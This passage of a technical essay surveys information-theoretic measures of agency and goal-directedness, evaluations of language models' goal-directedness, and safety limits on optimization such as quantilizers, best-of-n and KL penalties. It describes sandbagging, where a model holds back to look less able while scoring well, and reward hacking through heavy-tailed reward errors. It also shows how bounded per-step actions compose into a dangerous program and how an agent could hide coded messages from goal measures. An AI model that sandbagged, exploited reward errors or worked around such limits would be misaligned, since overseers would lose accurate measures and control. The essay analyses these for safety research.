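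Transfer entropy in the opposite direction, from the marble's start to the agent's shift, ranks the two agents more sensibly, giving 4 bits for the perfect agent and 0 for the random one. This is the information that limits control in Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. But it measures how much the agent responds to the world, not how much the agent changes the world.

### Causes that act only together

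The random agent's 4 bits are also hard to interpret. Someone who knows only the shift or only the start can't predict the final slot at all.

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, argue that in such cases transfer entropy does not measure a flow of information from one process to another. Their first example works like a lamp with a button that toggles it. Each second, a coin toss decides whether someone presses the button. The lamp's next state is the XOR of the toss and the lamp's present state, and the transfer entropy from toss to lamp is 1 bit. But the toss alone doesn't help predict whether the lamp will be on. We could just as well start with the toss and then add the lamp's present state, and then the lamp's present state would seem to supply the whole bit. James and colleagues object to assigning the bit to either one, because it comes from both together.

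Transfer entropy can also miss an influence. Suppose separate fair coin flips set two switches every second, and a light is on one second later if the switches were in different positions and off if they matched. The transfer entropy from either switch to the light is 0, though together the switches determine the light completely. A variant called causation entropy, which also conditions on the other switch, gives 1 bit for each switch. These values add up to 2 bits, which is more than the light's 1 bit of uncertainty.

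The information two sources give about an outcome can be divided into four parts: what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what either would provide, and what they provide only in combination. Transfer entropy conditions on one source, which removes the information that either would provide but adds the information that requires both. It is therefore the sum of the other source's unique contribution and the combined information. James and colleagues think the unique part might be a good measure of flow, but there was no generally accepted way to calculate it.

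A later variant, intrinsic transfer entropy, leaves out the joint part. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) calculates it alongside ordinary transfer entropy because, if the two agree, the source's influence doesn't depend on such combinations. On the ring, intrinsic transfer entropy would be 0 bits for both agents, since the shift alone gives no information about the final slot.

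James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of how much one series reduces uncertainty about another, but they object to calling the result a flow. I don't read their objection as showing that the button has no influence. Someone who can both see the lamp and press the button controls the lamp completely, but a single number attached to the button can't represent control that depends on both abilities.

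### Measuring under intervention

Records of what happened often can't settle what causes what. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, therefore define information flow by intervention. They compare it to tracking a river by adding a dye that doesn't occur in the water naturally. An experimenter sets the source to various values, holds chosen other variables fixed, and measures how much the outcome depends on the source. The flow from A to B with S held fixed is

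Σ p(s) p(a|do s) p(b|do a, do s) log₂ [ p(b|do a, do s) / p̄(b|do s) ]

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes, and p̄(b|do s) is the average of p(b|do a, do s) over the values of a. The formula is that of conditional mutual information, with imposed values in place of observed ones.

One of their examples amounts to a lamp with two switches, X and Y, which always move together because the same coin toss sets both. The lamp depends only on X. Once Y is known, X adds nothing to the prediction, so the conditional mutual information between X and the lamp given Y is 0. But if an experimenter holds Y fixed and flips X, the lamp changes every time, and the flow is 1 bit.

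Now suppose the lamp follows X only when the switches agree, and comes on at random when they differ. They never differ in normal use, so the records are the same as before, but the flow from X is now only 0.31 bits. No formula that uses only the records could give the right flow for both lamps.

On the ring, the result depends on how the experimenter chooses the shifts. Ay and Polani weight each imposed action by how often the system would have produced it. The perfect agent would produce only one shift from each start, so its flow is still 0. If the experimenter instead sets the shift with a fair sixteen-sided die, the flow is 4 bits for both agents, or 0 with a magnet under slot 0. The flow then reflects the shift's control over the marble but no longer depends on the agent's own choices, so it measures potential influence, as empowerment does.

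The experimenter must also hold the starting slot fixed. If it varies at random, the flow from shift to final slot is 0, even when the die determines the shifts. James and colleagues conjectured that Ay and Polani's measure would have trouble with jointly acting causes too, and on the ring its value does depend on what else the experimenter controls.

### Information that a system needs to survive

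Intervention can also show which information matters to a system. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) defines semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to keep existing. Birds that have hidden food for the winter have a lot of this information. If they were moved to random places, they couldn't find their food, and more of them would die. Rocks in a field have none, since swapping them with rocks from another field wouldn't change how long they last.

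The calculation needs a viability function, a number for how well the system maintains itself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use the negative of the entropy of the system's state, because a living thing can exist in only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of its atoms. They scramble part of the information by making the system respond as if it couldn't distinguish certain states of the environment. The semantic information is the smallest amount of information that can remain without changing viability. They apply this both to information the system has at the start and to information it acquires over time, which they measure with transfer entropy.

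Suppose the perfect agent on the ring survives only if the marble ends up within one slot of slot 0. If the agent could no longer tell slot 0 from slot 1, slot 2 from slot 3, and so on, the marble would sometimes be one slot off, but the agent would always survive. Any further scrambling would sometimes kill it. So 3 of its 4 bits are semantic. The random agent has no information to scramble. An agent that always puts the marble in slot 7 has information with negative value, since scrambling all of it would raise the chance of survival from 0 to 3/16.

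*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to a simulated forager. The forager moves at constant speed and burns fuel. When it comes within 4 units of food, it turns towards the food and keeps going until it is within 1 unit, close enough to collect the food. Sensor noise makes it turn in a slightly wrong direction. If the error is spread evenly over a fraction η of the full circle, the sensor supplies log₂(1/η) bits about the direction of the food.

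The researchers ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels and used the average lifetime as the viability function. Lifetime hardly changed as the noise increased until the sensor supplied only about 3.64 bits, and then it fell steeply. The drop starts there because at 3.64 bits the heading is off by at most 14.5 degrees, which is just accurate enough to bring food 4 units away within reach. With less information, the forager sometimes misses. With good sensors, it survived for about 750 time steps on average, while the researchers' formula gives about 40 for a forager whose sensor is pure noise.

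The threshold depends only on how far the forager can see relative to how far it can reach. If it could see only 2 units, 2.58 bits would be enough. Speed and fuel consumption don't affect the threshold, and it stayed the same in tests of three other ways of searching for food.

Semantic information therefore separates useful information from useless information, which transfer entropy alone can't do. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function, and the result also depends on the time period and the boundary between system and environment. The measure also counts only information that helps a system survive, so a chess program that keeps running whether it wins or loses has no semantic information about the board, however well it plays.

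### Directed information and its conservation law

Transfer entropy covers one step at a time. Directed information, which James Massey defined in 1990, covers a whole exchange between two parties. If A₁, A₂, … are one party's signals and O₁, O₂, … are the other's replies, the directed information from A to O is

I(A→O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

Each term in directed information measures how much the signals so far help predict the next reply, given all the earlier replies. James and colleagues point out that directed information is essentially a sum of transfer entropies, so it has the same weaknesses.

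Massey and Massey proved in 2005 that the mutual information between the complete sequences of A and O is the sum of the directed information from A to O and the directed information from O to A. One direction leaves out signals sent in the same round so that nothing is counted twice.

On the ring, the agent observes the start, chooses a shift and then observes the final slot. The start and final slot together reveal the shift, so the shift shares all of its 4 bits with the two observations. The agents differ only in how those 4 bits are divided between the two observations.

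| Agent | From observations to action | From action to observations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits |
| Reaches slot 0 half the time | 1.05 bits | 2.95 bits | 4 bits |
| Random | 0 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |

### Plasticity and its trade-off with empowerment

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) uses directed information to define an agent's plasticity, which is how much its observations influence its actions. The paper defines empowerment as the directed information in the other direction, from actions to observations. To measure either over any part of an agent's life, it extends directed information to arbitrary windows of time and conditions on what happened before.

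The agent and environment are symmetric in this framework because each sends signals to the other. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment. For example, if Alice and Bob play poker and each observes only the other's actions, Alice's plasticity equals Bob's empowerment.

Abel and colleagues prove that the sum of an agent's plasticity and empowerment can't exceed a fixed limit. By the conservation law, the two add up to the mutual information between the actions and the observations, given the earlier history. This can't exceed what either the actions or the observations could carry, so the limit is the smaller of these two capacities. On the ring, a single choice among sixteen shifts can carry 4 bits, and all three agents in the table reach that limit.

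They illustrate the tension with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the light goes on and off at random whatever the mouse does, so the mouse can learn from it but can't affect it. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse never learns anything new from the light. In the rooms between, the lever works some of the time.

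The theorem assumes that the agent and environment take turns, and that the sets of possible actions and observations are finite. It applies to a particular agent in a particular environment, with plasticity and empowerment measured over the same pair of time windows, so an agent can be highly plastic at one time and highly empowered at another. An agent well below the limit can also increase both.

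Hadi's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* describes two small experiments that Abel presented in a 2026 talk. In both, an agent repeatedly chose between two options with uncertain rewards. As the agent made more of its choices at random, its plasticity fell, reaching zero when every choice was random. Agents that started with optimistic expectations tried both options more and had higher empowerment than pessimistic ones, which tended to stick to one. The experiments illustrate the definitions, but they don't show how often real agents come close to the limit.

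The word "empowerment" can be misleading when applied to a single agent. In the original sense, any agent that sees the marble has 4 bits of empowerment. Abel and colleagues' trade-off concerns the influence that one fixed agent exerts, and by that measure the perfect agent has zero empowerment. The theorem still allows an agent to observe a great deal and control the outcome reliably, as the perfect agent does.

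Plasticity has a similar problem. In a deterministic environment, every agent has zero plasticity because its past actions fully determine its observations. If the marble always started in slot 13, the perfect agent would always shift it by 3. It would succeed every time with zero plasticity and zero empowerment. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of observations on an agent's memory or beliefs instead, which could help when the agent can't remember everything it has seen.

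Plasticity can also be zero when the agent uses its observations every time. Suppose the perfect agent draws a new target slot at random before each game and doesn't reveal it. It still has to look at the marble to choose the right shift, but every shift is now equally likely from every start, so its plasticity is 0. Its empowerment is 4 bits. Both values are the same as for an agent that picks its shift at random.

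## Inferring the goal from behaviour: measures of goal-directedness

That agent differs from a random one because it has a goal, which measures of influence leave out. Measures of rarity include the goal, but someone has to supply it as an ordering of outcomes. Another approach is to infer the goal that would best explain an agent's behaviour.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what the system will do. MEG measures how much attributing a goal helps with that prediction.

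### Predicting actions from a goal

Real agents make mistakes, so the prediction has to allow for different levels of competence. MacDermott and colleagues use soft-optimal policies, which choose better actions more often. If the agent acts once, the probability of action a in situation s is

q(a|s) = e^(β × u(s,a)) / Z

where u(s,a) is the expected utility of the action and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β controls how reliably the policy picks good actions. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. For any given average utility, this is the most random policy that achieves it, so it assumes as little as possible about the agent.

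The score compares this prediction with uniform guessing, using whichever β predicts best:

MEG = max over β of the average of log₂ ( q(a|s) ÷ 1/n )

Here n is the number of available actions, and the average is over the situations the agent meets and the actions it takes. If the agent makes several decisions, their terms are added together.

In the paper's main example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best soft-optimal policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the score is 0.28 bits. (The paper uses natural logarithms and gets 0.19.) A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit.

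Suppose slot 0 on the ring is worth 1 and the other slots are worth 0. The perfect agent scores log₂(1 ÷ (1/16)) = 4 bits and the random agent scores 0. The agent that succeeds half the time scores 1.05 bits. Garrabrant's measure gives it the same score, because soft-optimal policies are Boltzmann optimizers applied to actions.

With the magnet under slot 0, every shift has the same utility, so every soft-optimal policy is uniform and every agent scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. They also prove that the score is between 0 and log₂ n per decision, and that rescaling the utilities doesn't change it, because β adjusts. If β were always 1, the mouse that always finds the cheese would score 0.82 bits, and doubling the utilities would raise this to 0.97.

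Since β can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit. This makes sense if the question is whether the mouse's results are an accident. Negating the score when an agent does worse than chance would distinguish the two mice.

Another theorem covers intermediate steps towards a goal. Suppose a lamp lights up when the marble is in slot 0, and the agent can affect the lamp only by moving the marble. The agent is then at least as goal-directed towards the marble's final slot as towards the lamp. The proof gives each slot the average utility of what the lamp does afterwards. Every policy then has the same expected utility for the slots as for the lamp, so any prediction of the agent's behaviour that assumes a goal for the lamp can also be made by assuming one for the slots. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal in earlier events, provided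 that the agent can affect the goal only through those events.

### Computing the score

For a task with many steps and a known utility function, the algorithm is:

1. Start with a guess for β.
2. Work back from the last step, giving each action a value that combines its immediate utility with what soft-optimal choices would achieve afterwards.
3. Turn these values into action probabilities, using the formula for q.
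4. Compare this policy's average utility with the agent's. If the agent does better, raise β, and if it does worse, lower β.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the two averages match, then calculate the score.

If the goal is unknown, the algorithm also searches a set of candidate utility functions, such as those a small neural network can represent, and keeps the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. The search can miss the best candidate, so its result is only a lower bound. Both versions require trying out policies in the agent's environment, so a record of past behaviour is not enough.

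MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in one top corner and heads for the other. A cliff runs along the top row between them, and a wind sometimes blows the agent towards it. The table gives some of the scores in the paper's units, each equal to 1.44 bits.

| Policy | Score for the true reward | Score for the best candidate found |
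|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of one square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of four squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Acts at random 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Acts at random 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Acts at random 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.09 |

A larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the policy was aiming at it. But the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better and the best candidate's score stayed high. In the first row, the search probably missed the best candidate, because the true reward would have scored 37.8.

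The fall from 37.8 to 2.4 is steep for a policy that acts at random only a tenth of the time. This is probably because, when the utility function is known, the score depends only on the agent's average utility. Random moves beside a cliff lower that average a lot, and a soft-optimal policy with the same average acts much more randomly. For a known goal, MEG therefore measures performance on an unusual scale.

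### How the choice of variables affects the score

Under MEG, as under empowerment, an agent with two buttons can't score more than 1 bit per decision, whatever the buttons do. The limit also depends on how the observer describes the actions. If we record only whether the agent chose the correct shift, there are two possible actions, so the perfect agent scores 1 bit instead of 4. The random agent scores 0.66 bits, because it chooses a wrong shift far more than half the time.

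The score also depends on the causal model, in particular on what the agent can see in it. Suppose an agent sees only which half of the ring the marble is in, and always picks a shift that works for one of the eight slots in that half. It succeeds one time in eight, which is the best it can do. It scores 1 bit if the model includes this limit on what it sees, but only 0.04 bits if the agent in the model sees the exact slot.

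The choice of target can change the result. An agent that always shifts the marble by 5 without looking scores 0 for any goal that concerns only the final slot. If the candidates include goals about the agent's own actions, it scores 4 bits, because it behaves exactly like an agent that wants to shift by 5. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score when such goals are included. They therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

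Leaving the real goal out of the candidates lowers the score. An agent that always puts the marble in slot 7 scores only 0.09 bits if slot 0 is the only candidate goal. Adding a goal for each slot raises its score to 4 bits. Now suppose the agent uses the marble to send a coded message, one symbol per game, with all symbols equally common. Its final slots look random, so it scores 0 for every goal about the final slot, even though it controls the marble perfectly. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a system is harmless.

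In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also object that the method models a single agent. If two mice respond to each other, predicting either one requires game theory, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable.

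MacDermott and colleagues accept part of this, since they describe the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Once someone has chosen the variables and the candidate goals, the score is a matter of fact, but there is no rule for choosing them. The level of detail is a practical problem too, since in CliffWorld a broad goal and a narrow one fitted the same behaviour. An experimenter could try to tell the two apart by blocking the nearest goal squares and seeing where the agent goes.

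Without such experiments, knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in new circumstances. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work. Doctors then want to use it for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier data equally well. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. Nobody can tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has learned, or predict which treatment it will choose as a result.

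### Measurements on language models

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticize earlier measures, including MEG, for not separating these. They define goal-directedness as

(the agent's average reward − a random agent's) ÷ (the best average reward its abilities allow − a random agent's)

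A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, even if it does badly. The agent that sees only half the ring scores 1. An agent that sees the marble clearly but succeeds only half the time scores 0.47. MEG ranks them the other way round, with at most 1 bit for the first agent and 1.05 bits for the second.

To estimate a model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues split tasks into parts and tested each part separately. The tasks involved stacking three to five virtual blocks. In one, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, measuring each block as often as it liked with a tool that had a typical error of 10%. The researchers first asked the model to estimate the height of a single block, then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it measured every block as well as it had measured that one. Other tasks required dividing blocks into two towers of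 similar height, sometimes with random disturbances and distracting text.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor tower anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but didn't eliminate the shortfall. Conversation length didn't explain most of the shortfall, because models usually did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in a single conversation.

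The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about a model. But the test left little room to measure improvement. According to *GDM paper*, a forum discussion of the study, the best models already scored over 95%, and even GPT-4 scored over 70%.

This measure also doesn't infer a goal. The researchers specify the goal in the prompt, and the score gives no information about any other goal the model may have. A model that held back on both the separate parts and the whole task would seem less able but could still get a high score.

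*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids with walls. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the path, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. They suggest the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

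The team then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were about 70% accurate, and usually placed the model and its goal close to their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues think this suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The evidence is suggestive, but some wrong moves would be right on an inaccurate reconstruction by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one.

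Errors can also indicate whether a system has a different goal. An agent that always puts the marble in slot 7 is consistently wrong, while one that scatters it around the ring is wrong at random. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) measured the random share of models' errors on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. This share grew as the models spent longer reasoning. The effect of model size was mixed. In one family of models, the larger versions' errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones.

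Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object that a coherent agent may also vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or because the agent doesn't care which answer it gives. They wrote 175 questions designed to avoid both problems, asked each model every question 20 times, and had another model group the answers into incompatible positions. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question. Models deliberately trained on narrow sets of bad examples were much less consistent. One of them, trained to write insecure code, described itself in five incompatible ways when asked who it was. The test counts only blatant contradictions, so it does not show that the leading models pursue stable goals.

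## Whether a limit on bits makes optimization safe

Even if nobody can tell what goal an AI system has, people may be able to limit how strongly the system pursues it. Such limits usually start from a baseline policy that people trust. The system might sample from the better actions the baseline would take, pick the best of a fixed number of the baseline's suggestions, or be penalized for diverging from the baseline. The strength of each limit can be measured in bits, but 4 bits of optimization under one can be far more dangerous than 4 bits under another.

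### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. A q-quantilizer starts with a baseline, which might be a list of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction q of the baseline.

On the ring, let the baseline be a random shift, and suppose only slot 0 counts. A 1/16-quantilizer that sees the marble always picks the right shift, so it is the perfect agent. A 1/4-quantilizer picks the right shift one time in four, because it is only one of the four shifts in the top quarter.

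The safety guarantee takes two lines to derive. Let D(a) be the baseline probability of action a, and Q(a) the quantilizer's. The quantilizer discards the worse actions and scales up the rest by 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

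A 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 10 times the baseline's, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if nobody knows what the harm is or how to measure it.

No policy with the same guarantee can do better than a quantilizer. If a policy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as in the baseline, it would break the guarantee in the case where only that action does harm. Within that limit, the best policy multiplies the baseline probabilities of the best actions by 1/q until the total reaches 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

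An older idea was to build an agent that accepts any good enough action. One objection is that such an agent might build a maximizer, since that would certainly be good enough. MIRI points out that a quantilizer would rarely do this if that action is rare in its baseline.

The guarantee limits hidden harm but not the loss of hidden benefits. Suppose half the baseline's actions do 100 units of good that the utility function leaves out, and the other half do 100 units of harm, so the two cancel out on average. If the harmful half scores higher on the utility function, a 1/2-quantilizer picks only harmful actions. The guarantee still holds, since expected harm has only doubled from 50 to 100, but the benefits that offset it are gone. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that a quantilizer has the best possible guarantee when these hidden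 benefits have an upper limit. Without such a limit, only imitating the baseline has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three computer games, using recordings of human play as the baseline and a misleading score as the goal. In one game, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent that maximized it leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximizers in all three games. A 0.01-quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied. There were only 380 recordings of pinball, so the top 1% provided only about four games to learn from.

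### Best-of-n and three ways to count it

Best-of-n sampling is simpler and much more common. A language model writes n answers, another model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

Best-of-n has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. It can choose an action a only if a is among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n × D(a), however bad the scores are.

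The measures of optimization disagree about how strong best-of-n is. If no two answers tie, its KL divergence from the baseline is

log₂ n − 1.44 × (n − 1)/n bits

or 2.65 bits for n = 16. Its average optimization power is 1.44 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), or 4.88 bits. The table compares it with a 1/16-quantilizer.

| Measure | Best of 16 | 1/16-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the baseline | 2.65 bits | 4 bits |
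| Largest increase in any action's probability | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Average optimization power | 4.88 bits | 5.44 bits |

Average optimization power is high partly because even a single random draw averages 1.44 bits. KL divergence is low because best-of-16 often returns answers from outside the top sixteenth, which keeps it closer to the baseline. A 4-bit limit on average optimization power would forbid best-of-16, while the same limit on either of the other two measures would allow it. A 4-bit limit on KL divergence would allow up to best-of-42.

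Ties lower both the KL divergence and the average optimization power. When only slot 0 on the ring counts, sixteen random shifts include the right one 64% of the time, which gives a KL divergence of 1.67 bits and an average optimization power of 2.58 bits.

### Average limits and worst-case limits

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any action can become than it was under the baseline. But a limit on KL divergence only constrains an average over what the agent does, so the agent can still make one rare action vastly more likely if it otherwise behaves much like the baseline.

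Suppose an event has a baseline probability p of one in a million. The cheapest way to raise this to P is to leave everything else in proportion, which costs

P log₂(P/p) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − p)) bits

With 4 bits to spend, P can reach about 0.24. A 4-bit quantilizer keeps the same event to 16 in a million.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes a stricter penalty based on chi-squared divergence. In its usual form, this is

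χ² = Σ D(a) × (P(a)/D(a) − 1)²

Squaring the ratio penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily. The paper's other reason for preferring chi-squared is that it shows how well a reward model's accuracy on the baseline's answers carries over to a new policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error under the new policy is at most √(1 + χ²) times its root-mean-square error under the baseline.

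A 1/16-quantilizer has a KL divergence of 4 bits and a chi-squared divergence of 15, so we can compare limits set at these values, each just loose enough to allow it.

| Limit | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million event | How rare an event must be to stay below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 4 bits | 24% | 1 in 10¹²³ |
| Chi-squared divergence of 15 | 0.39% | 1 in 150,000 |
| No action more than 16 times as likely | 0.0016% | 1 in 1,600 |

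These are worst cases. An agent with a KL limit has no reason to use the full limit to make one rare event more likely unless its objective gives that event an enormous value. But a flawed objective might do that, and the limit is meant to protect against flawed objectives.

### Limits over many actions

Limiting each action separately can give very little protection against a sequence of actions. Suppose an agent takes five actions in a row, each limited to 4 bits. The limit allows it to raise an action's probability from 1/16 to 1. If each action in a sequence has a baseline probability of 1/16, the whole sequence has a baseline probability of about one in a million, yet the agent can make it certain.

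If an agent is limited to 1 bit per keystroke and the baseline chooses between two keys at random, the agent has complete control of what it types. In 800 keystrokes it could write the short program from earlier that starts a superintelligent AI. Each keystroke is at most twice as likely as in the baseline, but the whole program is 2⁸⁰⁰ times as likely.

This matters less for harms that add up. If a robot waiter spills a few drinks a day, and the risk on each trip doesn't depend on earlier trips, then multiplying the risk on each trip by 16 multiplies the day's expected total by 16. The danger comes from actions that are harmless separately but harmful in combination. MIRI reports Taylor's own finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

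The alternative is to apply the limit to a whole plan. Choosing the best of 16 complete reports uses 2.65 bits, while choosing the best of 16 versions of each of 100 sentences uses 265. But an agent with 4 bits for 1,000 decisions has an average of 0.004 bits for each, so it can hardly depart from the baseline except in a few places. Sampling also takes a lot of computation at higher limits, because finding a plan in the top millionth requires generating and scoring about a million complete plans.

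### What happens to the true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the best-known evidence on KL limits. When developers train a language model to please people, they usually have it maximize the score of a reward model, a second network trained to predict people's preferences. Gao and colleagues studied what happens to the true reward as this score rises. Asking people would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then optimized against those.

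The true reward rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the results fitted

best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that d, or four times the divergence. The researchers settled on this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000, a divergence of about 14 bits.

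So there is a best amount of optimization, and for a given method KL divergence is a good measure of where it lies. It came at almost the same divergence for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. But reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare methods. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting the reward, and a well-aimed change that adds little divergence can alter the model's behaviour a lot.

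A KL penalty during training didn't help much either. In these experiments, the true reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. The researchers warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

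Random error in the scores can't by itself explain the fall. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for noise, but the true reward still rises by a constant fraction of the increase in score.

### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL limit fails when errors in the reward have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as its size grows. A policy can then get an arbitrarily high score with almost no divergence from the baseline and no gain in true reward.

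Suppose errors of at least t have a baseline probability of 1/t². Errors of 1,000 or more then occur once in a million answers. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 10 using 0.12 bits of optimization. Errors of a million or more occur once in a trillion answers. Producing them once in 100,000 answers also raises the average by at least 10, but uses 0.0002 bits. Making the errors larger and rarer can keep this gain while bringing the number of bits arbitrarily close to zero.

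This can't happen if the errors have light tails, as a bell curve does. If the errors are also independent of the true reward, and answers can be arbitrarily good, then gradually relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

Kwa and colleagues also analysed a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from everything above a threshold score. With heavy-tailed, independent errors, raising the threshold eventually brings the true reward back to the baseline's average, because nearly everything above the threshold scored that high through error. The quantilizer's bound on harm still holds, but the agent is no longer useful.

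Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, mainly by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring of these 1% of the time would use over 19 bits to gain only about 0.02 points, so these models seem safe from this particular failure. It is less clear that the errors are independent of the true reward, and they doubt it.

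A simple precaution is to put upper and lower limits on the reward. The optimal policy under a KL penalty is a Boltzmann optimizer with some power k. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it can't make any action more than e^k times as likely. The penalty then gives a worst-case limit too, provided training finds the optimal policy and k isn't large.

### How large a budget the data supports

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask how much divergence a reward model can support if it learned from M comparisons between answers. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove two limits on the gain over the baseline, both stated in natural logarithms.

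The limit from divergence follows from a standard inequality, which says that a policy with divergence K gains at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Choosing the best t gives σ√(2K), which explains why gains at first grow with the square root of the divergence. The limit from data holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nobody has learned anything about the rest. Even the best of 2M draws from a bell curve is, on average, no more than about σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean. The gain is therefore at most roughly

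σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log 2M)

so the useful budget grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. Ten times as many comparisons support only 3.3 more bits. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable choice of comparisons, baseline and reward model, an agent can come within a constant factor of the maximum gain.

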